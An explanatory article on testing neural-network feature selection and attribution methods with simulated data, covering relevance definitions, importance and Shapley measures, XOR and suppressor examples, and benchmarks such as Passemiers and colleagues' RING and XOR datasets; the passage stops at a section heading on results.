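# Testing which inputs a neural network uses, with simulated data

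## What it means for a network to rely on an input

Researchers use simulated data to test methods meant to find the important inputs of a neural network. Because they write the rule that produces the data, they know which inputs determine the answer and which are noise. They can then score a method's list of important inputs against the true list, which is rarely possible with data from a hospital or a laboratory.

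A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a row of numbers, called inputs (also features or variables), and computes an output that predicts a target. For example, the inputs might be a patient's age and blood pressure, and the target whether the patient has heart disease. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples with known targets. Training accuracy is the share of these examples that the trained network classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for examples not used in training. Test accuracy can be much lower than training accuracy because a network with enough weights can memorise its training examples.

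Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) alongside or instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### Three questions behind the word "important"

Someone who calls an input important may have any of three things in mind:

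1. The target depends on the input. This is a fact about the process that produced the data, and an input that enters the rule for the target is a *relevant* input.
2. Access to the input improves the accuracy that a network can reach. This depends on the data, but also on the other inputs available, the number of examples and the kind of network.
3. The output of one particular trained network changes when the input changes. This is a fact about a single set of weights, and such an input is a *used* input.

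Suppose a hospital trains a network to diagnose an infection, and the correct diagnosis depends on the patient's temperature in Celsius and a few blood tests. The records also hold the temperature in Fahrenheit and the patient's social security number. Although the diagnosis depends on the Celsius temperature, removing that column would not reduce accuracy, because the Fahrenheit column carries the same information, and the network may have learned to use Fahrenheit alone. The social security number has no bearing on infection and cannot help with new patients, but a network could still use it to memorise which patients in the training data were ill.

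The social security number example comes from Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, who used it to criticize an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of inputs sufficient to determine every training label. The number alone determines every training label, but it doesn't help predict labels for people not yet in the records. They also tested the decision-tree program C4.5 on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant inputs. It built a tree with 15 internal nodes, five of which tested irrelevant inputs, and its error rate was 24.3%. With only the three relevant inputs, the error rate fell to 11.1%.

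A perfect predictor that knew all the probabilities would never do worse with an extra input. Real learning algorithms sometimes do, even when the input is relevant. Kohavi and John's example has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a target that is 1 when X1 and X2 are both 1 or when X3 is 1. All three are relevant. But if the model can only express a plain "and" of inputs, its best choice is X3 alone, which is right in seven of the eight cases (87.5%), and adding X1 or X2 makes it less accurate. An irrelevant input can also be useful. An input that always equals 1 carries no information, but a simple classifier with its threshold fixed at zero may need it, because the weight on that input acts as an adjustable threshold. Kohavi and John thought such cases were rare in practice.

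### Selecting inputs and scoring a trained network

Feature selection means choosing which inputs to keep for prediction, and there are three kinds of method. A *filter* scores inputs from the data without using a model, for instance by their correlation with the target. A *wrapper* trains the model repeatedly on different sets of inputs and keeps the set with the best estimated accuracy. An *embedded* method selects inputs during training, for instance through a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Wrappers take a lot of computation. Even 20 inputs allow more than a million different sets, so in practice wrappers add or remove one input at a time and try only a small fraction of the sets.

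Attribution starts from a network that has finished training and gives each input a score for its part in the output.

- *Gradient* methods compute how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount.
- *Masking* replaces an input by a fixed or random value and measures how far the output moves.
- *Permutation* shuffles one input's values among the examples and measures how much the network's error grows.
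- A *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, is the average change in the output when an input joins a group of the others, over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

None of these attribution methods needs a second network. The Society of Actuaries (2018) explained that one such method leaves the input in place and removes only its information, so the network does not have to be retrained for each input. Attribution therefore takes little compute, but its result applies to only one set of weights. Filters mostly address the first of the three questions, wrappers the second and attribution the third. Errors arise when someone treats an answer to one question as an answer to another, for instance when a biologist runs an attribution method on a network and concludes from the result which genes cause a disease.

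### Why real data cannot settle whether a method is right

Real data usually come with no true list to compare against. Researchers developed many of the gradient methods for images, and judged them largely by looking at whether the highlighted pixels fell on the object in the picture, such as a dog. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) objected in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are* that people readily see patterns where there are none, and that nobody has a definite standard for which pixels in an image ought to count.

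A network can predict well even when many of its inputs are irrelevant, so accuracy may not show whether the inputs were well selected. In a 2003 competition at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers planted random inputs, called probes, among the real ones in five datasets. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, reports that the winning entry, which combined Bayesian neural networks with another technique, had the lowest error, 6.84% in the first round. It used 80.3% of the inputs, and 47.8% of those it used were probes. Another entry from the same team used 4.7% of the inputs, with hardly any probes among them, but its error was higher, at 8.20%.

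Belanche and González (2011), in *Review and Evaluation of Feature Selection Algorithms in Synthetic Problems*, also found that even a single method can select very different sets of inputs with almost the same accuracy. They ran one wrapper ten times on fresh samples from the same artificial problem, which had 24 relevant inputs, 12 copies of relevant inputs and 24 irrelevant inputs. In one run, the wrapper chose 30 relevant inputs or copies and 19 irrelevant inputs, and the classifier's accuracy was 0.876. In another, it chose 5 relevant inputs or copies and 2 irrelevant inputs, and the accuracy was 0.880.

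### Making a dataset with a known answer

*Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri, 2022) presents a small collection of datasets for this purpose. One of them, ANDOR, is simple enough to work through by hand.

The experimenter draws four inputs, X1 to X4, at random, each 0 or 1. A rule then computes the target, which is 1 if X1 and X2 are both 1 or if X3 and X4 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The experimenter adds ninety columns of random zeros and ones as irrelevant inputs, or decoys, which have no connection with the target or any other column. Kamalov and colleagues also added four redundant inputs, each the exact opposite of a relevant one, and two copies of the target with 30% of the values changed. The rule doesn't use these two copies, but they help to predict the target, so they can mislead a method that relies on correlation. The dataset has fifty rows.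 The experimenter gives the table to the method being tested, without the rule, and compares the inputs the method lists with X1 to X4.

Much of the difficulty comes from the small number of rows. A column of coin flips will agree with the target in at least 32 of 50 examples about 3% of the time. Among ninety such columns, around three will do so, and from the table alone they will look like weak but real predictors. With simulated data, the experimenter can make the test easier by drawing more rows or harder by adding more decoys, which isn't possible with a fixed set of patients.

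A careless simulation can also reveal which inputs are relevant. Passemiers and colleagues gave relevant inputs and decoys the same variance, so that no method could tell them apart by their spread, and shuffled the columns in case a method favoured the first ones. Researchers also have to decide how to score copies of relevant inputs. Kamalov and colleagues tested a method whose top four typically included only one of the first eight inputs, X8, and counted X8 as correct. X8 is the opposite of X4 and does not enter the rule, so accepting only X1 to X4 would have given the method a score of zero. Belanche and González accepted either a relevant input or its copy, but deducted marks for choosing both.

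### Scoring the list

*Precision* is the share of the selected inputs that are relevant. *Recall* is the share of the relevant inputs that the method selected. The *false positive rate* is the share of the irrelevant inputs that the method selected. Names vary from field to field. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls recall the true positive rate, and *Regression Trees and Random forest based feature selection* (2016), a study of malaria risk, calls precision "selection accuracy".

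Many methods rank the inputs and leave the user to choose a cut-off. For these methods, Passemiers and colleagues measured the share of relevant inputs among the top p, where p is the number of relevant inputs, and among the top 2p.

If a method ranks 20 inputs and places the 4 relevant ones 1st, 3rd, 5th and 11th, a user who keeps the top five gets three relevant inputs and two irrelevant ones.

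| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3 of 5 selected | 60% |
| Recall | 3 of 4 relevant | 75% |
| False positive rate | 2 of 16 irrelevant | 12.5% |
| Relevant inputs in the top p = 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Relevant inputs in the top 2p = 8 | 3 of 4 | 75% |

On average, a random ranking would put 20% of the relevant inputs in the top four. This baseline falls as the number of decoys grows, and is about 0.1% with 2 relevant inputs among 2,048.

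When many inputs are irrelevant, the false positive rate can be very low even if a larger share of the selected inputs are mistakes. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) reports a test of a method called SurvNet on 25 simulated datasets with 64 relevant inputs among 784. SurvNet selected about 71 inputs on average, including 63.96 of the 64 relevant ones. Recall was therefore almost perfect and precision was about 90%. The false positive rate was only 1% because it is the seven or so mistakes divided by the 720 irrelevant inputs.

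Which of two lists of inputs is better depends on how the list will be used, so no single score is enough to rank them. Belanche and González used a score that penalizes missing a relevant input more than including an irrelevant one. A run that chose 30 relevant inputs or copies and 19 irrelevant ones scored 0.730, while a run that chose 5 and 2 scored 0.412. The second run had the higher precision, 71% against 61%. A doctor who wants to miss no possible cause of a disease would reasonably prefer the first list, and a laboratory that must pay for every follow-up experiment the second.

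All these scores compare a method's output with the truth about the data. But an attribution method describes a network, and the network may not have learned the rule. If the network does not use a relevant input, an attribution score of zero for that input is correct about the network, but the comparison with the true list of relevant inputs still counts it as an error.

### Where the practice came from

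Researchers first used artificial problems to compare learning algorithms in general. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) reports a comparison that came out of a summer school on machine learning, held at Corsendonk Priory in Belgium in the summer of 1991. The problems concern 432 imaginary robots, which differ in six attributes such as head shape, jacket colour and whether the robot is smiling. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red, so only three of the six attributes are relevant. The rule in the second problem involves all six attributes, and the third problem has deliberate errors in 5% of its training labels.

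Thrun and colleagues compared accuracy, not lists of inputs. Their standard neural network classified every robot correctly in the first two problems and 93.1% of them in the third. Accuracy doesn't usually show which inputs a network's decisions depend on, but the perfect result on the first problem does, because the test covered all 432 possible robots. The network's classification followed the rule for every robot, so it never changed with the robot's smile.

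*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) made irrelevant inputs a subject of their own. It introduced Corral, an artificial dataset with the same rule as ANDOR, plus one random input and one that matches the target 75% of the time. Tree-building programs put the 75% input at the root, which left too few examples in each branch to find the rule. When Kohavi and John removed that input, the programs built the correct tree. This result was part of their argument for wrappers, since a filter would normally keep an input that predicts the target so well. Work on neural networks also began to use deliberate noise at about that time. *An Investigation of Preliminary Feature Screening Using Signal-to-Noise Ratios* (Sumrell, 1996) scored each input of a network against a noise input added as a reference.

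The 2003 competition set larger problems. Its one wholly artificial dataset, Madelon, has 500 inputs, of which 5 are informative, 15 are linear combinations of those 5, and 480 are probes (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2008). The organisers designed it so that no input is informative by itself, so any method that examines inputs one at a time fails.

Belanche and González then replaced the single test problem with a controlled experiment. They varied the numbers of relevant, irrelevant and duplicate inputs and the number of examples, and ran ten selection algorithms on three families of problems. They conceded that real problems may not resemble such data, but argued that an algorithm that fails under simple conditions is probably inadequate in general. This is a good reason to believe the failures, though it gives less support for trusting the successes.

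Some authors call relevant inputs *operative* and the rest *non-operative*. *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues, 2025) still uses these terms for simulations in which four of eight inputs enter the rule. "Non-operative" is a looser term than "irrelevant". In one of the paper's datasets, every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, so the four non-operative inputs carry a good deal of information about the target without entering the rule. In another, the rule is the same but the inputs are independent of one another, so the non-operative inputs are irrelevant in the strict sense.

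## What a loss of accuracy can show in theory

A simple way to measure what an input contributes is to remove it and see how much worse the predictions become. With a trained network, this loss of accuracy depends partly on how well the training went. The theory avoids this dependence by comparing the best possible predictions that use the input with the best possible predictions that don't.

### Importance as lost predictiveness

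Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, turned this comparison into a definition. For any set of inputs S,

importance of S = V(f, P) − V(g, P)

- *P* is the process that generates the data. It fixes the probability of every combination of inputs and target.
- *V* is a measure of predictiveness, such as accuracy or the AUROC. V(f, P) is the score that a function f would get on an endless supply of examples from P.
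- *f* is the best function of all the inputs, meaning that no other function has a higher V.
- *g* is the best function among those that ignore the inputs in S. It can combine the remaining inputs in any way.

The importance is never negative. A function that ignores S still counts as a function of all the inputs, so f is at least as good as g. The formula describes the data and contains no trained network, so its value is the same whichever network someone trains on them. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) used this definition in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* to build a test for the inputs of neural networks with yes-or-no targets.

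An experimenter who chose P can calculate the importance exactly. In one simulation by Williamson and colleagues, the four inputs are independent, and the probability that the target is 1 rises with 2.5 X1 + 3.5 X2. The best possible accuracy is about 93% with all the inputs, 79% without X1 and 69% without X2. The unrounded accuracies give an importance of 13.6 percentage points for X1 and 23.6 for X2. X3 and X4 don't affect the target, so their importance is zero.

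The answer also depends on the performance measure V. Suppose that the only input is a coin flip, and that the target is 1 in 90% of cases after heads and in 60% after tails. The best guess is 1 either way, so accuracy is 75% with or without the input, and the input's importance measured by accuracy is zero. But the input helps to rank the cases, which raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.7.

### An XOR target with a copied input

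Suppose a network has four inputs. Three of them, x1, x2 and x4, are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and x3 is an exact copy of x1. The target is x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise. So x1 and x2 are relevant, x3 is a redundant copy and x4 is irrelevant.

Each input is either available or not, so m inputs have 2^m subsets. Four inputs have 16 subsets, and the table gives the best possible accuracy for each subset.

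| Available | Neither x2 nor x4 | x2 | x4 | x2 and x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither x1 nor x3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| x1 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| x3 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| x1 and x3 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The six subsets that contain x2 and at least one of x1 and x3 allow perfect prediction. The other ten lack at least one of the two coin flips that determine the target. Whatever the values of the available inputs, the missing flip is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the target, so no function of those inputs can predict it with more than 50% accuracy.

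The importance of any set of inputs follows by subtraction.

| Removed | Best accuracy from the rest | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100% | 0 points |
| x2 | 50% | 50 points |
| x3 | 100% | 0 points |
| x4 | 100% | 0 points |
| x1 and x3 | 50% | 50 points |

The relevant input x1 and the noise input x4 both have an importance of zero. Removing x1 alone does not lower accuracy because x3 carries the same information, but removing both x1 and x3 lowers it by 50 points. An importance of zero therefore shows only that the other inputs can replace the one removed, not that the removed input is unrelated to the target.

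Starting from no inputs and adding one doesn't reveal x1 either, since each input alone gives 50% accuracy. This is a practical problem for wrappers that add inputs one at a time. Kohavi and John ran such a wrapper on an artificial problem with ten inputs, seven of them relevant. No single input gave better accuracy than always predicting the more common class, so the search stopped immediately and kept none. A more thorough search that started from all ten inputs found all seven relevant ones.

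Even the full table of 16 accuracies cannot show that x1 is the relevant input and x3 is the copy, because the rows for x1 and x3 are the same. No other analysis of the data can show this either, because every example would have been identical if the experimenter had used the rule x3 XOR x2. A score that rewards a method for choosing x1 and penalizes it for choosing x3 therefore depends partly on luck.

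For correlated inputs, Williamson and colleagues recommend using background knowledge to group them and measuring the importance of each group. Here, that correctly gives 50 points for x1 and x3 together. This method requires someone to know or discover which inputs belong together.

### Dividing the gain among the inputs

Shapley values offer another way to deal with copies. They were described earlier for the output of one trained network, but the same average can also be applied to the best possible accuracy. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, defined an input's share as the gain in predictiveness from adding it, averaged over all subsets of the other inputs. With p inputs, each subset has weight 1 / (p × C), where C is the number of subsets of the same size that can be formed from the other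 p − 1 inputs. This gives the same result as adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the input's gain over those orders.

In the XOR example, using all the inputs together raises the best accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points to divide among them. The noise input x4 never changes the accuracy, so we need to consider only the six orders in which the other three can be added. In each order, the input that first completes a pair of x2 with x1 or x3 brings the whole gain.

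| Order of arrival | Input that brings the 50 points |
|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | x2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | x1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | x3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x2 |
| x3, x2, x1 | x2 |

So x2 gets four sixths of the 50 points, or 33.3, x1 and x3 get one sixth each, or 8.3, and x4 gets none. The weights give the same result. For example, x1 helps only when added to {x2} or {x2, x4}. Each of these subsets has weight 1/12, and 50 × 2/12 is 8.3.

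Shapley shares always add up to the total gain, exact copies get equal shares, and an input that never helps gets nothing. Unlike the importance defined above, the Shapley share distinguishes x1 from x4. But its size is hard to interpret. Without the copy x3, x1 and x2 would get 25 points each. Adding x3 does not change the rule, but it raises the share of x2 to 33.3 and lowers the combined share of x1 and x3 to 16.7. A reader who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that x2 plays a larger part in the rule than x1.

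The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because it needs the best accuracy for every subset of inputs, and in practice each subset needs its own model. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion subsets. Williamson and Feng proved that a random sample of subsets is enough for a good estimate, as long as the number of subsets sampled grows in proportion to the number of examples.

A single number per input also doesn't show why the input helps. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) instead reports three gains: the gain from the input alone, and the smallest and largest gains from adding it to any subset of the others. It calls the smallest gain unique, and defines redundancy as the standalone gain minus the smallest gain, and synergy as the largest gain minus the standalone gain. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*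 (2024) describes a similar method. If the target were equal to x1, with x3 still a copy of x1, then x1 would have a standalone gain of 50 and a smallest gain of 0, so all 50 points would count as redundancy. In the XOR example, however, x1, x2 and x3 each have standalone and smallest gains of 0 and a largest gain of 50, so each gets 50 points of synergy and no redundancy, although x1 has an exact copy and x2 has none.

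Even knowing how well every subset of inputs predicts the target leaves some facts about the data undetermined. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows this with two processes. In the first, the target is the sum of two independent inputs. In the second, the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, and the target is their sum plus √6 times their product. In both processes, each input alone explains half of the target's variance and the two together explain all of it, because in the second process the extra information from the product exactly offsets the overlap between the correlated inputs. To tell the processes apart, König and colleagues also fit the best model that adds up a separate effect for each input. Whatever this model cannot reproduce comes from an interaction.

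### An input that only cancels noise

An input can be unrelated to the target and still improve the predictions. Suppose a clinic weighs its patients fully dressed and also records the weight of their clothes. The weight of the clothes may be unrelated to body weight, but subtracting it from the reading on the scale gives body weight exactly. An input that helps in this way is called a *suppressor*.

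In the smallest version, the target y and the noise d are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs are x1 = y + d and x2 = d.

- From x1 alone, the best accuracy is 75%. Half the time x1 is 2 or −2, which reveals y. The rest of the time x1 is 0, y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a guess is right half the time.
- From x2 alone, the best accuracy is 50%, because d is independent of y.
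- From both, it is 100%, because y = x1 − x2.

The importance of x2 is therefore 25 points and that of x1 is 50. Their Shapley shares are 12.5 and 37.5. A filter that selects inputs by their correlation with the target would discard x2, and accuracy would fall by a quarter.

The suppressor is neither relevant nor, in the strict sense, irrelevant, because it plays no part in producing the target but is related to x1. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should count such an input as important, but it does help predict the target.

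A relevant input can also look useless by itself. In an example from König and colleagues, students get four exam points for doing their homework and two for attending a review session. Students who did their homework tend to skip the session, so those who attended and those who did not both average three points. Attendance alone therefore explains none of the variance in the results, while homework alone explains 2.25 units and the two together explain 3. König and colleagues found a similar pattern in real wine data. Residual sugar and density rise together but have opposite effects on quality, so each is much more useful when the other is available.

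### Strong and weak relevance

Before these measures existed, Kohavi and John had shown that several definitions of relevance fail on a problem much like the XOR example. The target is X1 XOR X2, and X4 is always the opposite of X2. X3 and X5 are also opposites of each other, but have no bearing on the target. Under one definition, an input is relevant if knowing its value changes the probabilities of the target. No input is relevant in this sense, because none helps alone. Under another, an input is relevant only if it adds information about the target when all the other inputs are known. Only X1 does, since X2 and X4 can replace each other. Under a third definition, all five inputs are relevant, including X3 and X5.

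Kohavi and John concluded that relevance needs two degrees:

- An input is *strongly relevant* if removing it alone makes the best possible predictor worse.
- An input is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant, but adding it to some subset of the other inputs makes the best possible predictor better.

All other inputs are irrelevant. In the XOR example with a copy, x2 is strongly relevant, x1 and x3 are weakly relevant and x4 is irrelevant. In the suppressor example, both inputs are strongly relevant.

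These terms describe which inputs in the data can help predict the target, so the relevant inputs may differ from those in the experimenter's rule. The copy x3 is weakly relevant although the rule does not use it, and the suppressor is strongly relevant although it is independent of the target. Strong relevance is close to having an importance above zero, but it is formally defined by probabilities, not accuracy. The coin flip that moved the probability of the target between 60% and 90% is therefore strongly relevant, even though removing it does not affect accuracy.

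Weak relevance is common in neural network inputs because of how people encode categories. A colour with four possible values usually becomes four inputs, one per colour, where exactly one input is 1 and the others are 0. Any one of these inputs can be worked out from the other three, so none of them is strongly relevant, even if colour alone determines the target.

### Why the best inputs for a learner can differ

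The best possible predictor must use every strongly relevant input and may need some of the weakly relevant ones. A real learning algorithm learns from a limited number of examples and can express only some rules, so it may predict more accurately with a different set of inputs.

The Corral dataset shows that the best set of inputs can differ between algorithms. The input that matches the target 75% of the time misled the tree-building programs, but it helped naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class. Kohavi and John measured its accuracy as 87.5% with the four relevant inputs and 90.6% when they added this input. Naive Bayes cannot express the rule exactly, so an input that roughly matches the target improves its predictions.

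Leaving out a relevant input can also raise accuracy. In the third of the robot problems from 1991, the rule involves a robot's jacket colour, its body shape and the object it holds. A simpler rule with only jacket colour and body shape is right for 97.2% of the robots. The held object matters for the remaining 2.8%, which is about three of the 122 training examples, and some of the training labels are wrong. A decision-tree program reached 90.3% accuracy with all six attributes and 97.2% with only jacket colour and body shape.

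A wrapper is therefore right to leave out the held object for that program and that amount of data, even though the omission would count as a mistake in a score based on the list of relevant inputs.

### What irrelevant inputs cost when data are limited

An irrelevant input costs nothing when data are unlimited, but an algorithm with limited data first has to discover which inputs to ignore.

A very simple algorithm for the XOR target memorises the target for every combination of inputs in the training data and guesses on new ones. If x1 and x2 are the only inputs, there are four combinations, and 50 examples will almost certainly include all of them, so the accuracy is 100%. Adding ten irrelevant coin flips as inputs raises the number of combinations to 4,096. Fifty examples then cover about 1.2% of them, and the accuracy falls to about 50.6%. With enough examples, the training data would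 include every combination and the accuracy would return to 100%.

Neural networks generalise better than this, but they also need more examples as the number of irrelevant inputs grows. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) studied the XOR of two inputs among d coin flips. She proved that a two-layer network trained in the standard way learns the rule almost perfectly from a number of examples proportional to d times a power of the logarithm of d. The training signal is weak at first because no single input helps predict the XOR, but some units gradually become more sensitive to the two relevant inputs. These units then grow faster than the others and come to dominate the output.

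The same problem requires far more data if training barely moves the weights from their starting values. The number of examples must then grow with the square of d, the number of inputs, so ten times as many inputs would require about a hundred times as many examples. The network that Glasgow analysed would need a little over ten times as many. Her theorem holds for large d and does not give the number of examples needed for a particular dataset.

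A 2004 theorem by Andrew Ng helps to explain why standard networks are sensitive to irrelevant inputs. The theorem covers algorithms whose predictions stay the same when the data is rotated, which replaces the original columns with mixtures of them. Such an algorithm does not treat the original columns as special, so it has to learn which directions in the data to ignore. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. Decision trees do treat the original columns as special, because they test one column at a time.

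In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found evidence for this explanation in real datasets. When they added columns of random numbers, standard networks lost more accuracy than tree-based models. When they rotated the data instead, the networks became more accurate than the tree-based models.

Some newer networks are much less sensitive to uninformative inputs. *TabPFN* (2022) introduced a network that trains in advance on many simulated tables and then makes predictions for a new table without further training. The first version lost accuracy when its developers added uninformative inputs, while LightGBM, a tree-based program, stayed roughly constant. The developers suggested including more such inputs in the simulated tables. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tested TabPFN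 on 1,500 examples with two informative inputs and reported that the AUROC stayed high and stable as added random inputs raised the total from 4 to 512. The problem was fairly easy, with an AUROC of 0.974 with six random inputs, so harder rules or fewer examples might give a different result.

Having many independent irrelevant inputs can also bias the estimated importance of the relevant ones when samples are small. Williamson and colleagues found this bias in simulated data, and it disappeared as the samples grew.

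## Simulated tests of feature selection

In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (December 2024), Passemiers, Folco and colleagues tested 20 methods on five artificial datasets. The paper supersedes their 2023 study. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, half of them positive, and a yes-or-no target that depends on only some of the inputs. For four of the datasets, the team started with only the relevant inputs and added irrelevant ones until the table had 2,048 columns.

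### Five datasets with known rules

In these four datasets, every input is a random number between 0 and 1.

- *RING* has two relevant inputs, which act as coordinates in a square. An example is positive if its distance from the centre of the square is within 0.1151 of 0.35, so the positive examples form a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.47.
- *XOR* also has two relevant inputs. An example is positive if one of them is above 0.5 and the other below.
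- *RING+XOR* has four relevant inputs. An example is positive if the first two place it in a ring or the other two satisfy an XOR rule. Both conditions are stricter than before, which keeps the share of positives at one half.
- *RING+XOR+SUM* has six relevant inputs. It tightens the first two conditions again and adds a third way to be positive: the sum of the last two inputs plus some random noise must be at least 1.4074.

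The fifth dataset, *DAG*, comes from a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that shows which variables influence which. Seven inputs cause the target, directly or through other variables. Another 74 do not cause the target but correlate with it, for instance because they share a cause with it. DAG is therefore the most realistic of the five datasets and the only one in which an input outside the rule can help predict the target.

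### The methods and the network

Ten of the 20 methods are attribution methods for a trained network. Saliency maps, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, input × gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and deconvolution pass a signal back from the output to the inputs. Feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling change the inputs and measure how the output changes. Each method scores the inputs separately for every example, and Passemiers and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over examples not used in training.

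Five methods are networks that select inputs while they train: LassoNet, CancelOut (in two versions), DeepPINK, FSNet and the concrete autoencoder. Two methods use a random forest of 500 decision trees, which vote on the class. One scores each input by how much the trees' splits on it separate the classes, and the other, TreeSHAP, computes Shapley values for the same forest. The last three methods are filters. Mutual information measures how much one input reveals about the target. mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) selects inputs that are informative about the target but overlap little with one another. Relief compares each example with its nearest neighbours in its own class and in the other class, and gives higher scores to inputs that differ between the classes.

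The standard network had two hidden layers of 16 units each. To discourage memorising, the team penalised large weights, added a little noise to the inputs, and stopped training when the error on held-out examples had not fallen for five epochs (passes through the training data). They ran each test six times, keeping a different sixth of the examples for testing each time, which left only about 670 for training. With m inputs, this network has 16m + 305 weights, or 337 for two inputs and 33,073 for 2,048 inputs.

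### How LassoNet, CancelOut and DeepPINK choose inputs

LassoNet extends the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of every coefficient and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, added a direct connection from each input to the output of an ordinary network g:

output = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + g(x)

Training minimises the prediction error plus λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It must also respect a limit on the weight W_jk from each input j to each unit k of the first hidden layer:

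|W_jk| ≤ M |θ_j|

If the penalty sets θ_j to zero, every weight from input j must also be zero, so the network no longer uses that input. The constant M controls how much the hidden layers can add. When M = 0, the model is the ordinary lasso, and when M is very large, the limit has no effect.

Training starts with all the inputs and raises λ in small steps until no inputs are left. The user keeps the model that predicted best on held-out data. Lemhadri and colleagues tried this on Boston house prices, with 13 real inputs and 13 columns of random noise. The test error was lowest with 13 inputs, 12 of which were real.

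The network can still use XOR inputs under this limit, even though a direct connection from such an input does not improve prediction. Each training step adjusts θ_j and the hidden weights of input j together, so large hidden weights keep θ_j away from zero.

CancelOut is a simpler method that multiplies every input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns along with its other weights. In unnir's code for *CancelOut*, the gate is the sigmoid of a trainable weight, so large negative weights give gates near 0 and large positive weights give gates near 1. The gates start mostly open, and an input counts as unimportant if its gate closes during training.

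The original penalty pulls each gate's weight towards zero, but the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the gates stay half open. Passemiers and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the sum of the weights, which pushes them below zero and closes the gates. They also tested a version whose gates must add up to 1, but with 2,048 inputs the average gate is 1/2048, so the rest of the network receives very weak signals.

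*DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compares each real input with a *knockoff*, an artificial input that carries no extra information about the target. Knockoffs have the same distribution and the same correlations as the real inputs, and swapping some real inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the inputs unchanged. When the inputs are independent of one another, as in RING and XOR, fresh random numbers from the same distribution can serve as knockoffs.

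The first layer of DeepPINK joins each input to its own knockoff, and both start with equal weights. During training they compete, and a relevant input should end up with much more weight than its knockoff. The method squares the importance of the input and subtracts the square of the knockoff's importance. For an irrelevant input, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are mistakes. The user sets a tolerated share of mistakes q, and the method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

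(1 + number of differences at or below −t) / (number at or above t) ≤ q

and selects the inputs at or above t. If ten inputs pass the threshold and one difference lies at or below −t, the estimate is 2/10, or 20%. With q = 20%, the rule can never select fewer than five inputs, because even with no negative differences it needs 1 divided by the number selected to be at most 0.2. It could therefore never return just the two relevant inputs of RING or XOR. Passemiers and colleagues avoided this problem by using only DeepPINK's ranking.

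Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK on 1,000 examples with up to 3,000 inputs. In one series, the target was a weighted sum of 30 relevant inputs plus noise. In the other, it was half the cube of a weighted sum of ten relevant inputs, plus noise. With 3,000 inputs, DeepPINK found 97% of the relevant inputs in the first series and all of them in the second, and about 5% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant. An ordinary network that received the same knockoffs without the pairing layer found 43% of the relevant inputs in the first series and 31% in the second. However, both targets rise or fall steadily with each relevant input, so neither series tests a target like XOR.

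Another weakness of DeepPINK's score is that it can be zero for inputs the network uses, as XOR shows. The score multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products, so positive and negative paths can cancel. For inputs of 0 or 1, a network can compute x1 XOR x2 exactly by adding two hidden units, max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). The path from x1 has a weight of +1 through one unit and −1 through the other, so the sum for x1 is zero, and the same is true for x2.

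A later knockoff method avoids this cancellation. In *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) trained a network under a range of penalties and recorded the strongest penalty at which each weight stayed nonzero. An input's score is the sum of these values over its first-layer weights. None of the values is negative, so they cannot cancel, but the network must be retrained for every penalty.

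### Results on RING, XOR and their combinations

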